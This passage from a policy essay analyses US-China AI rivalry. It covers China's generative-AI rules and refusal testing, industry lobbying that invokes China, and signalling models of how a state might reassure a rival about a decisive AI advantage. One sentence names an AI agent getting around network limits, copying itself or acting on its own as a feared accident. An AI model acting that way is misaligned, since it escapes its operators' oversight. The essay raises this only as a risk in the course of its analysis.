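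Beijing's more immediate fear is probably losing access to technology it needs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* reports that in 2019 China's natural science foundation paid six lead scholars and dozens of researchers to study "chokepoint" technologies, which a foreign supplier could cut off. In a commentary published by Fudan University, one scholar argues that in President Trump's second term the United States has moved from restricting China's access to critical technology towards competing for control of the world's AI ecosystem. Publication by a leading university shows only that this opinion was acceptable to express in public.

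Exclusion from AI technology can still threaten the regime, because the Party justifies its rule partly by making people richer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2017 AI plan as part of an economic strategy to find new sources of growth, and says the leadership saw AI as a way to help close the technological gap with the United States. Losing access to the technology behind future growth could reduce support for the Party even if the United States were not trying to overthrow it. An American promise not to overthrow the Party would do little to reduce that risk, while continued access to chips might do more.

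### China's own safety measures

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set out tests for these duties. Developers must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and their model must refuse at least 95% of a set of prompts it should not answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

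These rules resemble safety precautions in that they can slow a company down and let the state keep a chatbot off the market. However, much of the testing looks for forbidden content, and a model that passes could still evade its operators' control. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would not apply to a model that a laboratory uses for its own research or that the military keeps for itself, and in a race between states the most dangerous systems would be of these kinds.

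Other measures address accidents more directly but are mostly voluntary. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, lists loss of human control over advanced AI as a danger, and a second version a year later gave it more attention. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangerous weaknesses. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not require models to pass any test.

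China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories. It is a network of researchers and has no power to block the release of a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its members, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. The framework proposes "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

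The leading companies have published less about such risks. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with almost no safety information and added a safety evaluation when Nature published the R1 paper in September. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave DeepSeek and its competitor Zhipu failing grades for safety, although no company it graded scored above a C+. The institute acknowledged that its index relied partly on Western habits of disclosure. Chinese companies may report test results to regulators without publishing them, so published documents probably understate how much testing they do.

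### Why regime security pulls both ways

Rulers who fear a foreign lead have a reason to remove rules that slow their companies, but if they also fear their own citizens, they have a reason to keep those rules. Both pressures were visible in 2023. The April draft of the Interim Measures would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published three months later, required only effective steps to improve accuracy, added the exemption for research and included more language about encouraging innovation.

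China loosened the draft rules after ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were. This is probably the clearest case of China relaxing AI rules while worried about its position, but the economy was also weak, and Chinese companies and scholars had criticised the draft as unworkable. The government gave up some political control for speed by relaxing accuracy requirements that many developers could not have met. It kept the ban on subversive content, which was the part of the draft that most directly protected the Party.

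Rulers who worry about control at home also have reasons to worry about AI accidents. The Party cannot discipline an AI agent that gets around network limits, copies itself or acts on its own. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and in April 2025 he told it that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. The armed forces face a similar problem. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024) describes the Chinese military as struggling to balance political control with technological progress.

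Fear of an accident can have the same effect as reassurance. In the race models, enmity is a government's loss if its rival wins divided by its loss in a disaster. Suppose Beijing values its own safe success at 100, an American success at 40 and a serious AI accident at 0. It would lose 60 points from an American success and 100 from an accident, so its enmity is 0.6. If it then decides that an accident would probably also bring down the Party, and values it at −50, the loss from an accident grows to 150 and enmity falls to 0.4. With the lead used in the earlier examples, that would allow the leading side to raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.75 without any promise from Washington.

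The benefit depends on which accidents the leaders have in mind. Fear of a chatbot insulting Xi will lead them to fund better filters, while fear of an AI system that its operators cannot stop may lead them to fund longer tests and closer supervision inside laboratories. China's binding rules suggest that the first fear has had more influence so far, but the newer frameworks suggest that the second is becoming more influential.

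Beijing's desire for control can also push it to develop AI faster. Johnson argues that achieving AGI would allow Beijing both to close the gap with American firms and to bind the most advanced models to the Party's system of government. Leaders who think this way don't have to choose between control and progress, so their fear of foreign AI would lead them to build their own sooner, with careful attention to its politics and perhaps less to its reliability.

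### Safety rules as a way to slow others

A less sympathetic reading is that Beijing supports international AI rules to hold back the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China expects to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Party would make sure that Chinese organisations could ignore it. They also argue that because China is behind in both leading models and the hardware to run them, it gains from anything that slows everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

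The second reason is plausible. A country that is behind benefits from a general slowdown if it can keep moving, and other governments have adopted principles that suited their interests. But Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or official as evidence that this is Beijing's plan. They argue from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. That history is a reason to insist on verification, but it does not show why China wants rules now.

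A frightened China would also call for global rules, because a government that fears what the leader might do would want to slow it down, so the call fits either motive. Beijing's response to rules that burdened China itself, such as outside inspection of its laboratories, would be more informative. China's domestic rules are only weak evidence against the idea that it wants to restrain only other countries, since the Party would want to control chatbots even if no foreigners were watching.

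The kind of rule Beijing supports may also help show whether it is using safety as a pretext for catching up. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models after release, longer American testing before release would delay them too, so demanding it would be a poor way to catch up. A cap on the computing power used for training would serve that purpose much better, especially for a country with fewer chips to restrict.

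### The same argument in Washington

Americans who oppose AI regulation often invoke China. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer traces the argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

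The companies make the same case to the federal government. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, to support proposals ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Google's submission and argues that treating AI leadership as national security turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. A legislator who could otherwise judge a testing requirement on its merits will find it much harder to vote for one that colleagues describe as losing to China.

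This lobbying's effect on policy is less certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not companies used them in risky settings. Some of those who warn about China are surely sincere, and some want AI regulated themselves. Anthropic has repeatedly warned about Chinese AI and also called for a slower pace of development. Transformer has its own connections to the debate. Its main funder has close links with Anthropic, and the article's author and editor helped write an academic paper that the article draws on.

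Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's warnings to earlier cases when groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper behind Transformer's article, who concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. If he is right, Chinese reassurance would have only a limited effect on American safety policy. A company that cites China to argue against regulation would still dislike the regulation if Beijing became less threatening, although fewer legislators might listen.

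American talk of a race also reaches China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

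## How a state can make peaceful intentions believable

A line about dominance in an American policy document can alarm people in Shanghai, but a friendlier line may not calm them, because friendly words are harder to believe than hostile ones. A restrained government has good reason to say that it wants peace, and so does an aggressive one that hopes to catch its rival off guard. An aggressive government has much less reason to announce its aims, so foreigners tend to believe it when it does.

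Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if making it involves no sacrifice or risk for the speaker. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is restrained. If the rival would promise peace whatever its intentions, the promise should leave that estimate at 50%. Cheap talk does little to create trust, though it can help two states that already trust each other agree on what to do next.

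People seem to give more weight to a state's conduct than to its statements. Powers and Strange (2023) showed members of the American public and staff at US foreign policy think tanks scenarios about a hypothetical rising power. They varied whether the country's foreign aid and investment supported the existing international order or challenged it. Supportive behaviour generally made the country seem less threatening than supportive statements did.

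### Why the cost matters

A costly signal is an action that gives evidence of a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose or risk too much by taking it. In signalling models, a state's hidden intentions are its type, which here is either restrained or aggressive. Scrapping landing craft is a costly signal because an aggressive state would lose its means of invasion, while a restrained one would lose little.

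A state can signal peaceful intentions through a sunk cost, which it bears now whatever it does afterwards. It can also tie its hands, which means making a promise that will hurt it only if it breaks the promise later. A president who stakes his reputation with voters on a treaty has tied his hands to some extent. This reassures the rival only if the president would lose more than he could gain by breaking the treaty.

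To make its peaceful intentions believable, a state has to do something that would hurt an aggressive state more than a restrained one. Publicly burning $10 billion to demonstrate goodwill wouldn't be enough, because an aggressive government that expected to gain $50 billion by lulling its rival would burn the same amount.

### How much trust cooperation requires

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance on this idea. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and each knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

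| Outcome for a state | If it is restrained | If it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Both states compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

An aggressive state does better by competing, no matter what its rival does. A restrained state wants to cooperate, but only if its rival will too.

In this theory, a state's trust, t, is the probability it assigns to its rival being restrained. If a restrained rival would cooperate, a restrained state that cooperates gets 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3t − 1. If it competes, it averages t. It should therefore cooperate only when t is above one half.

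The threshold rises with the harm that misplaced trust would do. If a state loses L rather than 1 when its rival exploits it, it needs trust above L/(1 + L). A loss of 4 requires 80% trust, and a loss of 99 requires 99%. A trade ministry could work with a foreign partner it only moderately trusts, but rulers who expect misplaced trust to cost them power would need to be almost certain.

Trust also has to run in both directions, since a frightened rival may compete even if it is restrained.

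### The size of the first step

In Kydd's theory, states build trust by playing the game twice. The first round has different, usually smaller, stakes. Each state sees what the other did before they face the main choice. The difficulty is deciding how large the first stakes should be.

Suppose an aggressive state can either seize a share a of everything at stake now, which would end its rival's trust, or hold back, gain that trust and seize the remaining 1 − a later. If a is 20%, it holds back, because it can seize 80% later. A restrained state would also hold back, so the rival learns nothing. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which different types of state act alike. If a is 60%, an aggressive state seizes that share now, because waiting would get it only 40%. A state that holds back must therefore be restrained. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and so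 reveal themselves. Holding back reveals a state's intentions only when a is more than one half, so small first steps reveal little.

That threshold is lower when the rival is sceptical. If the aggressive state expects its restraint to win trust only half the time, waiting is worth (1 − a)/2, and it will seize its chance once a exceeds one third. Modest restraint is therefore more informative when both sides know that the rival is hard to fool.

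A government that already fears a possible enemy would be reckless to trust it with the chance to seize 60% of everything. A useful first step must be large enough to tempt an aggressive state but small enough for a restrained one to risk.

Kydd's game always contains such a step. Let α be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. With the payoffs above, the calculation for a separating equilibrium is as follows:

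1. An aggressive state that competes at once gains 2α if its rival is restrained, which averages 2αt. It gains nothing in the second round, because its rival now distrusts it.
2. If it cooperates first, it gains α from a restrained rival or loses α to an aggressive one. It can then exploit a restrained rival for 2. Competing at once is better for it when α is above 2t.
3. A restrained state that cooperates first gains 2α from a restrained rival or loses α to an aggressive one. It gains another 2 in the second round if the rival is restrained. If it competes first, it averages αt and then gets nothing. Cooperating is better for it when α is below 2t/(1 − 2t).

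When trust is below one half, the upper limit is always above the lower one, which leaves a range of first steps that only a restrained state would take.

| Initial trust | Smallest step that exposes an aggressive state | Largest step a restrained state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are. In Kydd's game they are more willing, because misplaced trust hurts both types equally but only an aggressive state gives up a profitable opportunity by cooperating. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's later conclusion that restrained states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

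That is true in the model, but the table shows that the first stakes must fall within a narrow range when trust is very low. At 33% trust, they can be from two-thirds of the second stakes to twice as large. At 5%, they must be between 10% and 11% of the second. A government can't measure the stakes of a diplomatic gesture that precisely, and it would also need to know how much its rival trusts it.

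Fear for the regime makes reassurance even harder. If both types lose 5 instead of 1 from misplaced trust, the range at 33% trust shrinks from 0.67–2.00 to 0.18–0.22. Kydd's condition could also fail altogether if restrained leaders had more to lose from misplaced trust than aggressive ones, perhaps because they had prepared less for a conflict. There might then be no first step that only restrained leaders would take.

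### Osgood's plan for starting small

Long before Kydd's model, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a programme of reassurance in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind. It does not make the concession conditional on a response, and it keeps making concessions for a while even if the rival does not respond. If the rival reciprocates, the state makes larger concessions. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists only as firmly as it must to restore its position. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so that no single concession puts its survival at risk.

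Kydd's logic exposes a weakness in the plan to make concessions that grow over time. An aggressive state that can betray its rival only once will wait for the best opportunity. If successive steps would let it seize gains worth 10, 20 and then 70, it will cooperate through the first two. The most revealing test therefore comes last, when a betrayal does the most damage.

Dividing the stakes more evenly would help. With ten steps worth 10 each, an aggressive state gains nothing by waiting, and if it is at all impatient, it will betray its rival at the first step. States can divide the stakes this way with troops or warheads, which they can withdraw in batches, but not with a prize that arrives all at once, as a decisive lead in AI might.

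Kydd's game also omits some of the plan's strengths. A concession announced in advance is harder to dismiss as an accident or a budget cut, and asking for a response lets the state find out how its rival understood the gesture. That could matter because, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated version of the security dilemma, a state sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one. The two sides eventually return to cooperation if both can see how the act came across, but if the state that acted does not know that its rival misread it, there can be a substantial probability of permanent conflict even when such mistakes are extremely rare.

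### Whether a state can ever know enough

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars that includes John Mearsheimer, doubt that reassurance can work at all. They argue that a state can never be certain of another's intentions and, because survival comes first, has to prepare for the worst. They also think there is hardly ever a first step that a restrained state would take and an aggressive one would not. Any meaningful gesture is too dangerous when states are frightened, even for a restrained one, and if states are secure enough to make gestures safely, an aggressive state will make them too and wait for a better moment.

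Yoder and Haynes reply that offensive realists contradict themselves when they say a state must always assume the worst about its rival. Offensive realists also assume that states are rational, and a rational state cannot ignore evidence about its rival. Yoder and Haynes are right about the logic. In Kydd's model, a restrained state needs only enough trust to pass the threshold for cooperating, which is less than certainty.

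When rulers could lose power by trusting a rival wrongly, they need to be so confident of its peaceful intentions that it makes little practical difference whether they demand certainty or 99% confidence. The realist argument is therefore much stronger for threats to a regime's survival than for ordinary disputes. It might also describe how people behave, even if it does not describe how rational states should behave.

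### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested that possibility by running Kydd's game at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, two randomly paired players learned their own types and the chance that the other was restrained (one third, one half or two thirds). They chose whether to cooperate, saw each other's choice, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent reward, and then played a second round. In that round, a restrained player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting the other, 33 cents if both competed, and nothing if the other player exploited them. The first round's stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second.

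As Kydd predicted, cooperating in the first round was stronger evidence of restraint when that round was worth more. Aggressive players often cooperated when the first round was worth little, but did so much less as its value rose. Restrained players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players who saw their counterpart cooperate also became more trusting as the stakes rose. But high stakes frightened many restrained players out of cooperating, so pairs of restrained players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had been of intermediate value.

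However, restrained pairs cooperated far less often than the model predicted. Under the model, they should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all trust levels combined, the highest rate Yoder and Haynes observed was just over 40%, when first-round stakes were 0.6. Even with high initial trust, the rate peaked at 54%. With low initial trust, restrained pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes, where reassurance should have worked best.

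Much of this caution was a mistake. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a restrained player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round, compared with 65 cents by competing. Yet restrained players competed 43% of the time when cooperating would have been better for them on average. Those who competed guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

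Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to international politics. If so, the effect of a gesture may depend as much on who governs the rival state as on how much a state gives up or risks by making it. A few deeply suspicious leaders can also make others more cautious, because cooperating with someone who always expects betrayal is dangerous even if that person has no aggressive aims.

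These results are more discouraging because the design favoured the theory. The players knew the exact payoffs and probability that their counterpart was restrained, information no government has. Yoder and Haynes had also added the higher levels of trust after preliminary trials with trust at one third produced much less cooperation than the model predicted.

### How people judge a familiar enemy

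Unlike the students at Purdue, who had no history with their anonymous counterparts, governments and voters usually have firm opinions about a rival before it offers anything. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied how such opinions affect reassurance. It used two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

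The people who had least needed reassurance changed their beliefs most in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed Americans further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and find fault with information that does not. In Kydd's game, everyone agrees on how large a sacrifice a gesture is, but people may disagree about a real agreement. A sceptic might decide that Iran had given up only what it no longer wanted, while a more trusting person saw a serious sacrifice.

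A gesture that encourages only the doves in a rival government may still change its policy if the doves are close to winning the argument. For example, if Chinese officials were divided over whether to let companies shorten their safety tests, American restraint might strengthen those who already wanted longer tests. It would achieve much less if the officials who most feared the United States controlled the decision.

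Hostile acts also seem to count for more than friendly ones. Kim found this in a survey experiment on how people respond to another country's costly signals, and it fits the negativity bias in international politics that Johnson and Tierney describe in *Bad World* (2019). Even with a modest bias, one hostile act can more than cancel a friendly one. Suppose a friendly act doubles an observer's estimate of the odds that a country is restrained, and a hostile act cuts those odds by two-thirds. If the observer starts at a 50% chance, one act of each kind lowers it to 40%.

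Giving more weight to hostile acts than to friendly ones can be rational, though. When little is at stake, aggressive states have good reason to imitate restrained ones, so a friendly act is weak evidence of a state's intentions and a hostile act may be strong evidence. When a great deal is at stake, a friendly act may be the stronger evidence, because a restrained state may act aggressively out of fear, while an aggressive state has little reason to hold back. A government that treats all hostile acts as equally revealing will mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one.

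### From students and voters to leaders

None of these experiments sampled the people who would decide how China or the United States responds to a rival's promise. Yoder and Haynes argue that students probably make more mistakes than experienced officials, which should have made Kydd's predicted pattern harder to find. They found it anyway, which is a good reason to think the mechanism is real. But their cooperation rates are less useful, because a figure of 40% or 54% might be too low for governments if officials are more rational than students.

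It could also be too high. Leaders have much more to lose than a dollar, and their rivals may have deceived them before. Yoder and Haynes cite research in which military officers differed from students in their choices, how much information they gathered and how they handled uncertainty. Studies comparing elites with the public have generally found that both respond similarly to experimental scenarios. That supports using surveys to learn the direction of an effect, but most of those elites were not rulers who believed that a wrong guess could end their careers or their regime.

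Leaders also make decisions in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and they changed their views less after receiving new information. Resolve is willingness to stand firm in a dispute, and an adversary can have it without being aggressive. But if groups are just as reluctant to change their views about an adversary's intentions, a cabinet or a Politburo would be harder to reassure than its members individually.

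Public opinion surveys are more directly relevant in a democracy, because voters can punish a president for responding to a rival's gesture or for ignoring it. They are less useful for understanding the pressures on China's leaders, who do not face competitive national elections.

### Domestic politics as a signal

A government too frightened to make a gesture abroad may still be able to show peaceful intentions through domestic policy. Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* that domestic policy choices are often more useful for building trust between rivals than foreign policy moves such as arms reductions. Domestic choices can reveal a state's foreign policy intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival a chance to take advantage, according to Penn State's summary of the reasoning in *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

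In Kydd's game, a restrained state hesitates to take a large first step because its rival might exploit it. The outcome of cutting a missile force depends heavily on whether the rival cuts its own, but freeing political prisoners has mostly domestic consequences, which do not depend on the rival's response. This largely removes the upper limit on the size of the first step, so a government can do something dramatic, as Gorbachev did when he freed dissidents.

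The domestic choice must have some connection to foreign policy, because a rival could learn nothing about plans for war from, for example, a change to parking fines. Illiberal choices can also reassure. After the 1961 coup in South Korea, the new military government reassured Washington partly by suppressing communists, since American officials cared mainly about which side it would take in the Cold War.

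The argument is harder to apply to a regime that fears subversion. Freer speech and a freer press might reassure many Americans about China, but the Communist Party thinks either could bring about its downfall. Even restrained Chinese leaders would therefore find it extremely dangerous to send such a signal. Foreign governments could also use a more open press to spread propaganda.

Rules on AI testing would threaten the Party less, and a country benefits from safer systems even if its rival does nothing in return. But such rules slow a country down in a race, so their value still depends partly on what the rival does. They are also an ambiguous signal of peaceful intent, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals with AI would also want to keep control of its own systems.

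## Why a coming decisive advantage undermines promises

Even if a domestic reform, or a first step of the kind Kydd describes, convinced Beijing that the current American government was restrained, Beijing might still be afraid, because the evidence would be about a government that cannot yet dominate anyone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that the commitment problem can lead to war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly and would both rather avoid fighting.

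### How growing power spoils a bargain

War destroys some of whatever two states are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both would prefer. Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to settle on one partly because a state that is gaining power cannot commit itself to a division it will soon be able to overturn. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large the shift in power has to be to prevent a settlement.

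Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, could fight a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so war is worth 40% to each, and both would prefer an equal split. Now suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. A could then expect 64% from a war and would accept nothing less in peace, which leaves B with 36%. B does better by fighting now for 40%. If A's chance would rise only to 70%, A could insist on 56%, and B would keep 44% and have no reason to fight.

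This calculation assumes that both states care mainly about the long run. Bargaining then fails when the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the share that survives a war, exceeds the share the war destroys. A state that grows slowly can compensate its rival along the way, so a bargain should be easier to keep if AI changes the balance of power gradually, as the Chinese experts in Mazarr's account expect. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in capability. Powell's bargain is also most likely to fail in that case.

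In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried that Russia, as it grew stronger, would back Slavic causes in the Balkans and so destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push that far, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Even a Russia with no desire for conquest would have been tempted to use its new strength. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

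The Austrian fear was close to a fear for regime security. The restraint that Patell and Guest discuss would not fully address such a fear, because a far stronger United States could press China to open its internet or change its political system without threatening its survival as a country.

### A signalling game about AI

Fearon assumes that motives are no secret. Patell and Guest add uncertainty about them, adapting earlier models by Fearon and Powell to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Their game has three stages:

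1. State A learns whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal of size m. State B knows only how likely each type is.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If B has waited, A obtains its advantage and either exploits it or leaves it unused. Exploiting it costs B an amount V_B, which is larger than c. It brings an aggressive A a gain of V_D and a restrained A nothing. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero.

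The paper uses only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Each side loses 20 from an attack, B loses 100 if A dominates it, and an aggressive A gains 60 from dominating B.

### Why a costly gesture is not enough

Suppose B will attack unless A pays a sunk cost, such as a large sum spent now purely to demonstrate goodwill:

- A restrained A avoids an attack that would cost it 20, so it will pay up to 20.
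- An aggressive A avoids the same attack and can later gain 60 from its advantage, so it will pay up to 80.

A restrained A will accept a sunk cost of at most c, while an aggressive A will accept one of up to V_D + c. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained type, so a sunk cost cannot separate the two types for any values in the game.

Sunk costs are more informative when a state wants to show that it will fight than when it wants to reassure a rival. Mobilising troops is expensive, and a state that cares more about a dispute has more reason to pay for it. With reassurance, the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being left alone, so it also has the most reason to accept a sunk cost. In Kydd's two-round test, an aggressive state that cooperates gives up a profitable chance to cheat, but a state waiting for a decisive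 advantage gives up very little by behaving well until it has that advantage.

Instalment costs, which A will bear in future whatever it does, have the same defect. An example is a series of non-cancellable annual payments to an international fund. Like a single payment now, these costs are worth 20 to a restrained A and 80 to an aggressive one. Patell and Guest accept that spending might help indirectly, because voters who have paid for a promise may be angrier when their leader breaks it. But that anger would be a penalty for breaking the promise, so the spending would work by tying A's hands.

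### Making betrayal expensive

When A ties its hands with a promise, it loses m only if it breaks the promise by exploiting its advantage. A restrained A loses nothing by making the promise, because it never intends to exploit its advantage. An aggressive A would gain 60 − m by breaking the promise, so if m is at least 60, it has nothing to gain and leaves its advantage unused.

Both types then make the promise, so B learns nothing about which type it faces. B waits anyway, because neither type would break its word. This pooling equilibrium exists only if m is at least V_D. The promise works by changing what A will later want to do, so B would be safe even if it still believed that American leaders were thoroughly aggressive. The same threshold applies to what Patell and Guest call a reducible cost, a deposit that A pays in advance and recovers only if it leaves its advantage unused.

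If the penalty is below the threshold, the promise has no effect on an aggressive A. With a penalty of 50, A would still gain 10 by breaking its promise. In practice, B cannot know exactly how much domination is worth to A, so from B's perspective, raising the penalty reduces the risk of betrayal gradually. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is aggressive, and that an aggressive A's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would have a 40% chance of breaking its promise, so the overall chance of betrayal would be 20%.

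Tying hands can also reveal A's type, but only in the odd case where an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because B might later catch up. Let r be the loss it expects from leaving the advantage unused. The types separate if r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c. With the numbers above, r must be at least 20 and the penalty m at least 80. An aggressive A then refuses to make the promise and accepts an attack, because keeping or breaking the promise would be at least as bad as being attacked.

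In that outcome, B learns exactly which type of A it faces, but the result is worse for peace than pooling because B attacks every aggressive A. A large enough penalty would have kept the peace with both types. A state that wants to avoid war therefore gains more from making betrayal unprofitable than from proving its good character.

### When the promise comes due

The penalty for breaking a promise has to hurt A after it has gained its advantage, when almost everything that might have punished it has become weaker. Breaking the promise may therefore hurt A much less later than it would today. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

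Even a public promise may not bind a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage. American voters might punish a president for breaking his word, but perhaps not if he broke it to a foreign adversary and made the United States dominant by doing so. Other governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state that no longer needs their cooperation could ignore them. Suppose A could gain 60 by breaking its promise, and would lose 70 in reputation if it did so before gaining its advantage but only 15 afterwards. The promise looks safe when A makes it, but A would benefit from breaking it once it has the advantage, which is when B needs the promise to hold.

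Financial penalties have a similar weakness. A deposit equal to 5% of a country's income would equal only 0.5% of its income if powerful AI made its economy ten times larger. An aggressive A might also use its new strength to seize the deposit. Patell and Guest think that a country would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that this would be enough.

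A's intentions may also change. Signalling models usually leave out this type-shift problem by giving each state a fixed type. Elections and resignations replace leaders, and leaders who stay in office can change their minds. The United States will elect a new president in 2028, so an advantage that arrived in 2030 would belong to a government not yet chosen. Beijing could read the current administration's intentions correctly and still learn little about that later government's. It may also suspect that overwhelming power would tempt almost anyone, since no official has ever held so much.

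Let p be the chance that A ends up exploiting its advantage. If B waits, it loses V_B with probability p, for an average loss of p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. B therefore waits only if:

p ≤ c/V_B

With c = 20 and V_B = 100, B can tolerate a chance of betrayal of up to 0.2.

In their appendix, Patell and Guest define p as the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive. In their game, that change is not quite enough to break the promise, because a penalty of at least V_D would restrain a newly aggressive government too. The promise fails only if A becomes aggressive and the penalty no longer outweighs what A could gain, so p is better read as the chance that both happen. This reading combines the two problems, since a change of government gives A the motive to break the promise and the shift in power removes the penalty.

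The threshold depends heavily on how B values its losses. If B's rulers consider losing power four times as bad, so that V_B is 400, they can tolerate a chance of only 0.05. If attacking would start a war that meant a loss of 80 for them, and domination would mean a loss of 100, they would wait even at 0.8. Nuclear-armed rivals can therefore stay at peace with very little trust. When war would be worse for B than domination, B never attacks, so peace doesn't require reassurance.

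### How doubt helps

So far B has been certain that A will gain its advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary could doubt this in two ways. It might not believe that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or it might not believe that the United States is on course to get one. Let q be the chance B gives to A actually obtaining the advantage. B's expected loss from waiting falls to q × p × V_B, and the condition becomes:

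p ≤ c/(q × V_B)

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and an 80% chance that A would get it if so. Then q, the chance that A gains a decisive advantage, is 0.4, and B will wait even if the chance of betrayal is 0.5. If q falls below 0.2, B will wait even if it is sure that A would exploit the advantage. A modest promise can therefore be enough when B doubts that A will gain a decisive advantage, though it would be useless if B were convinced.

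Believing that the advantage would be temporary also helps, because the promise then has to last only until B catches up. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

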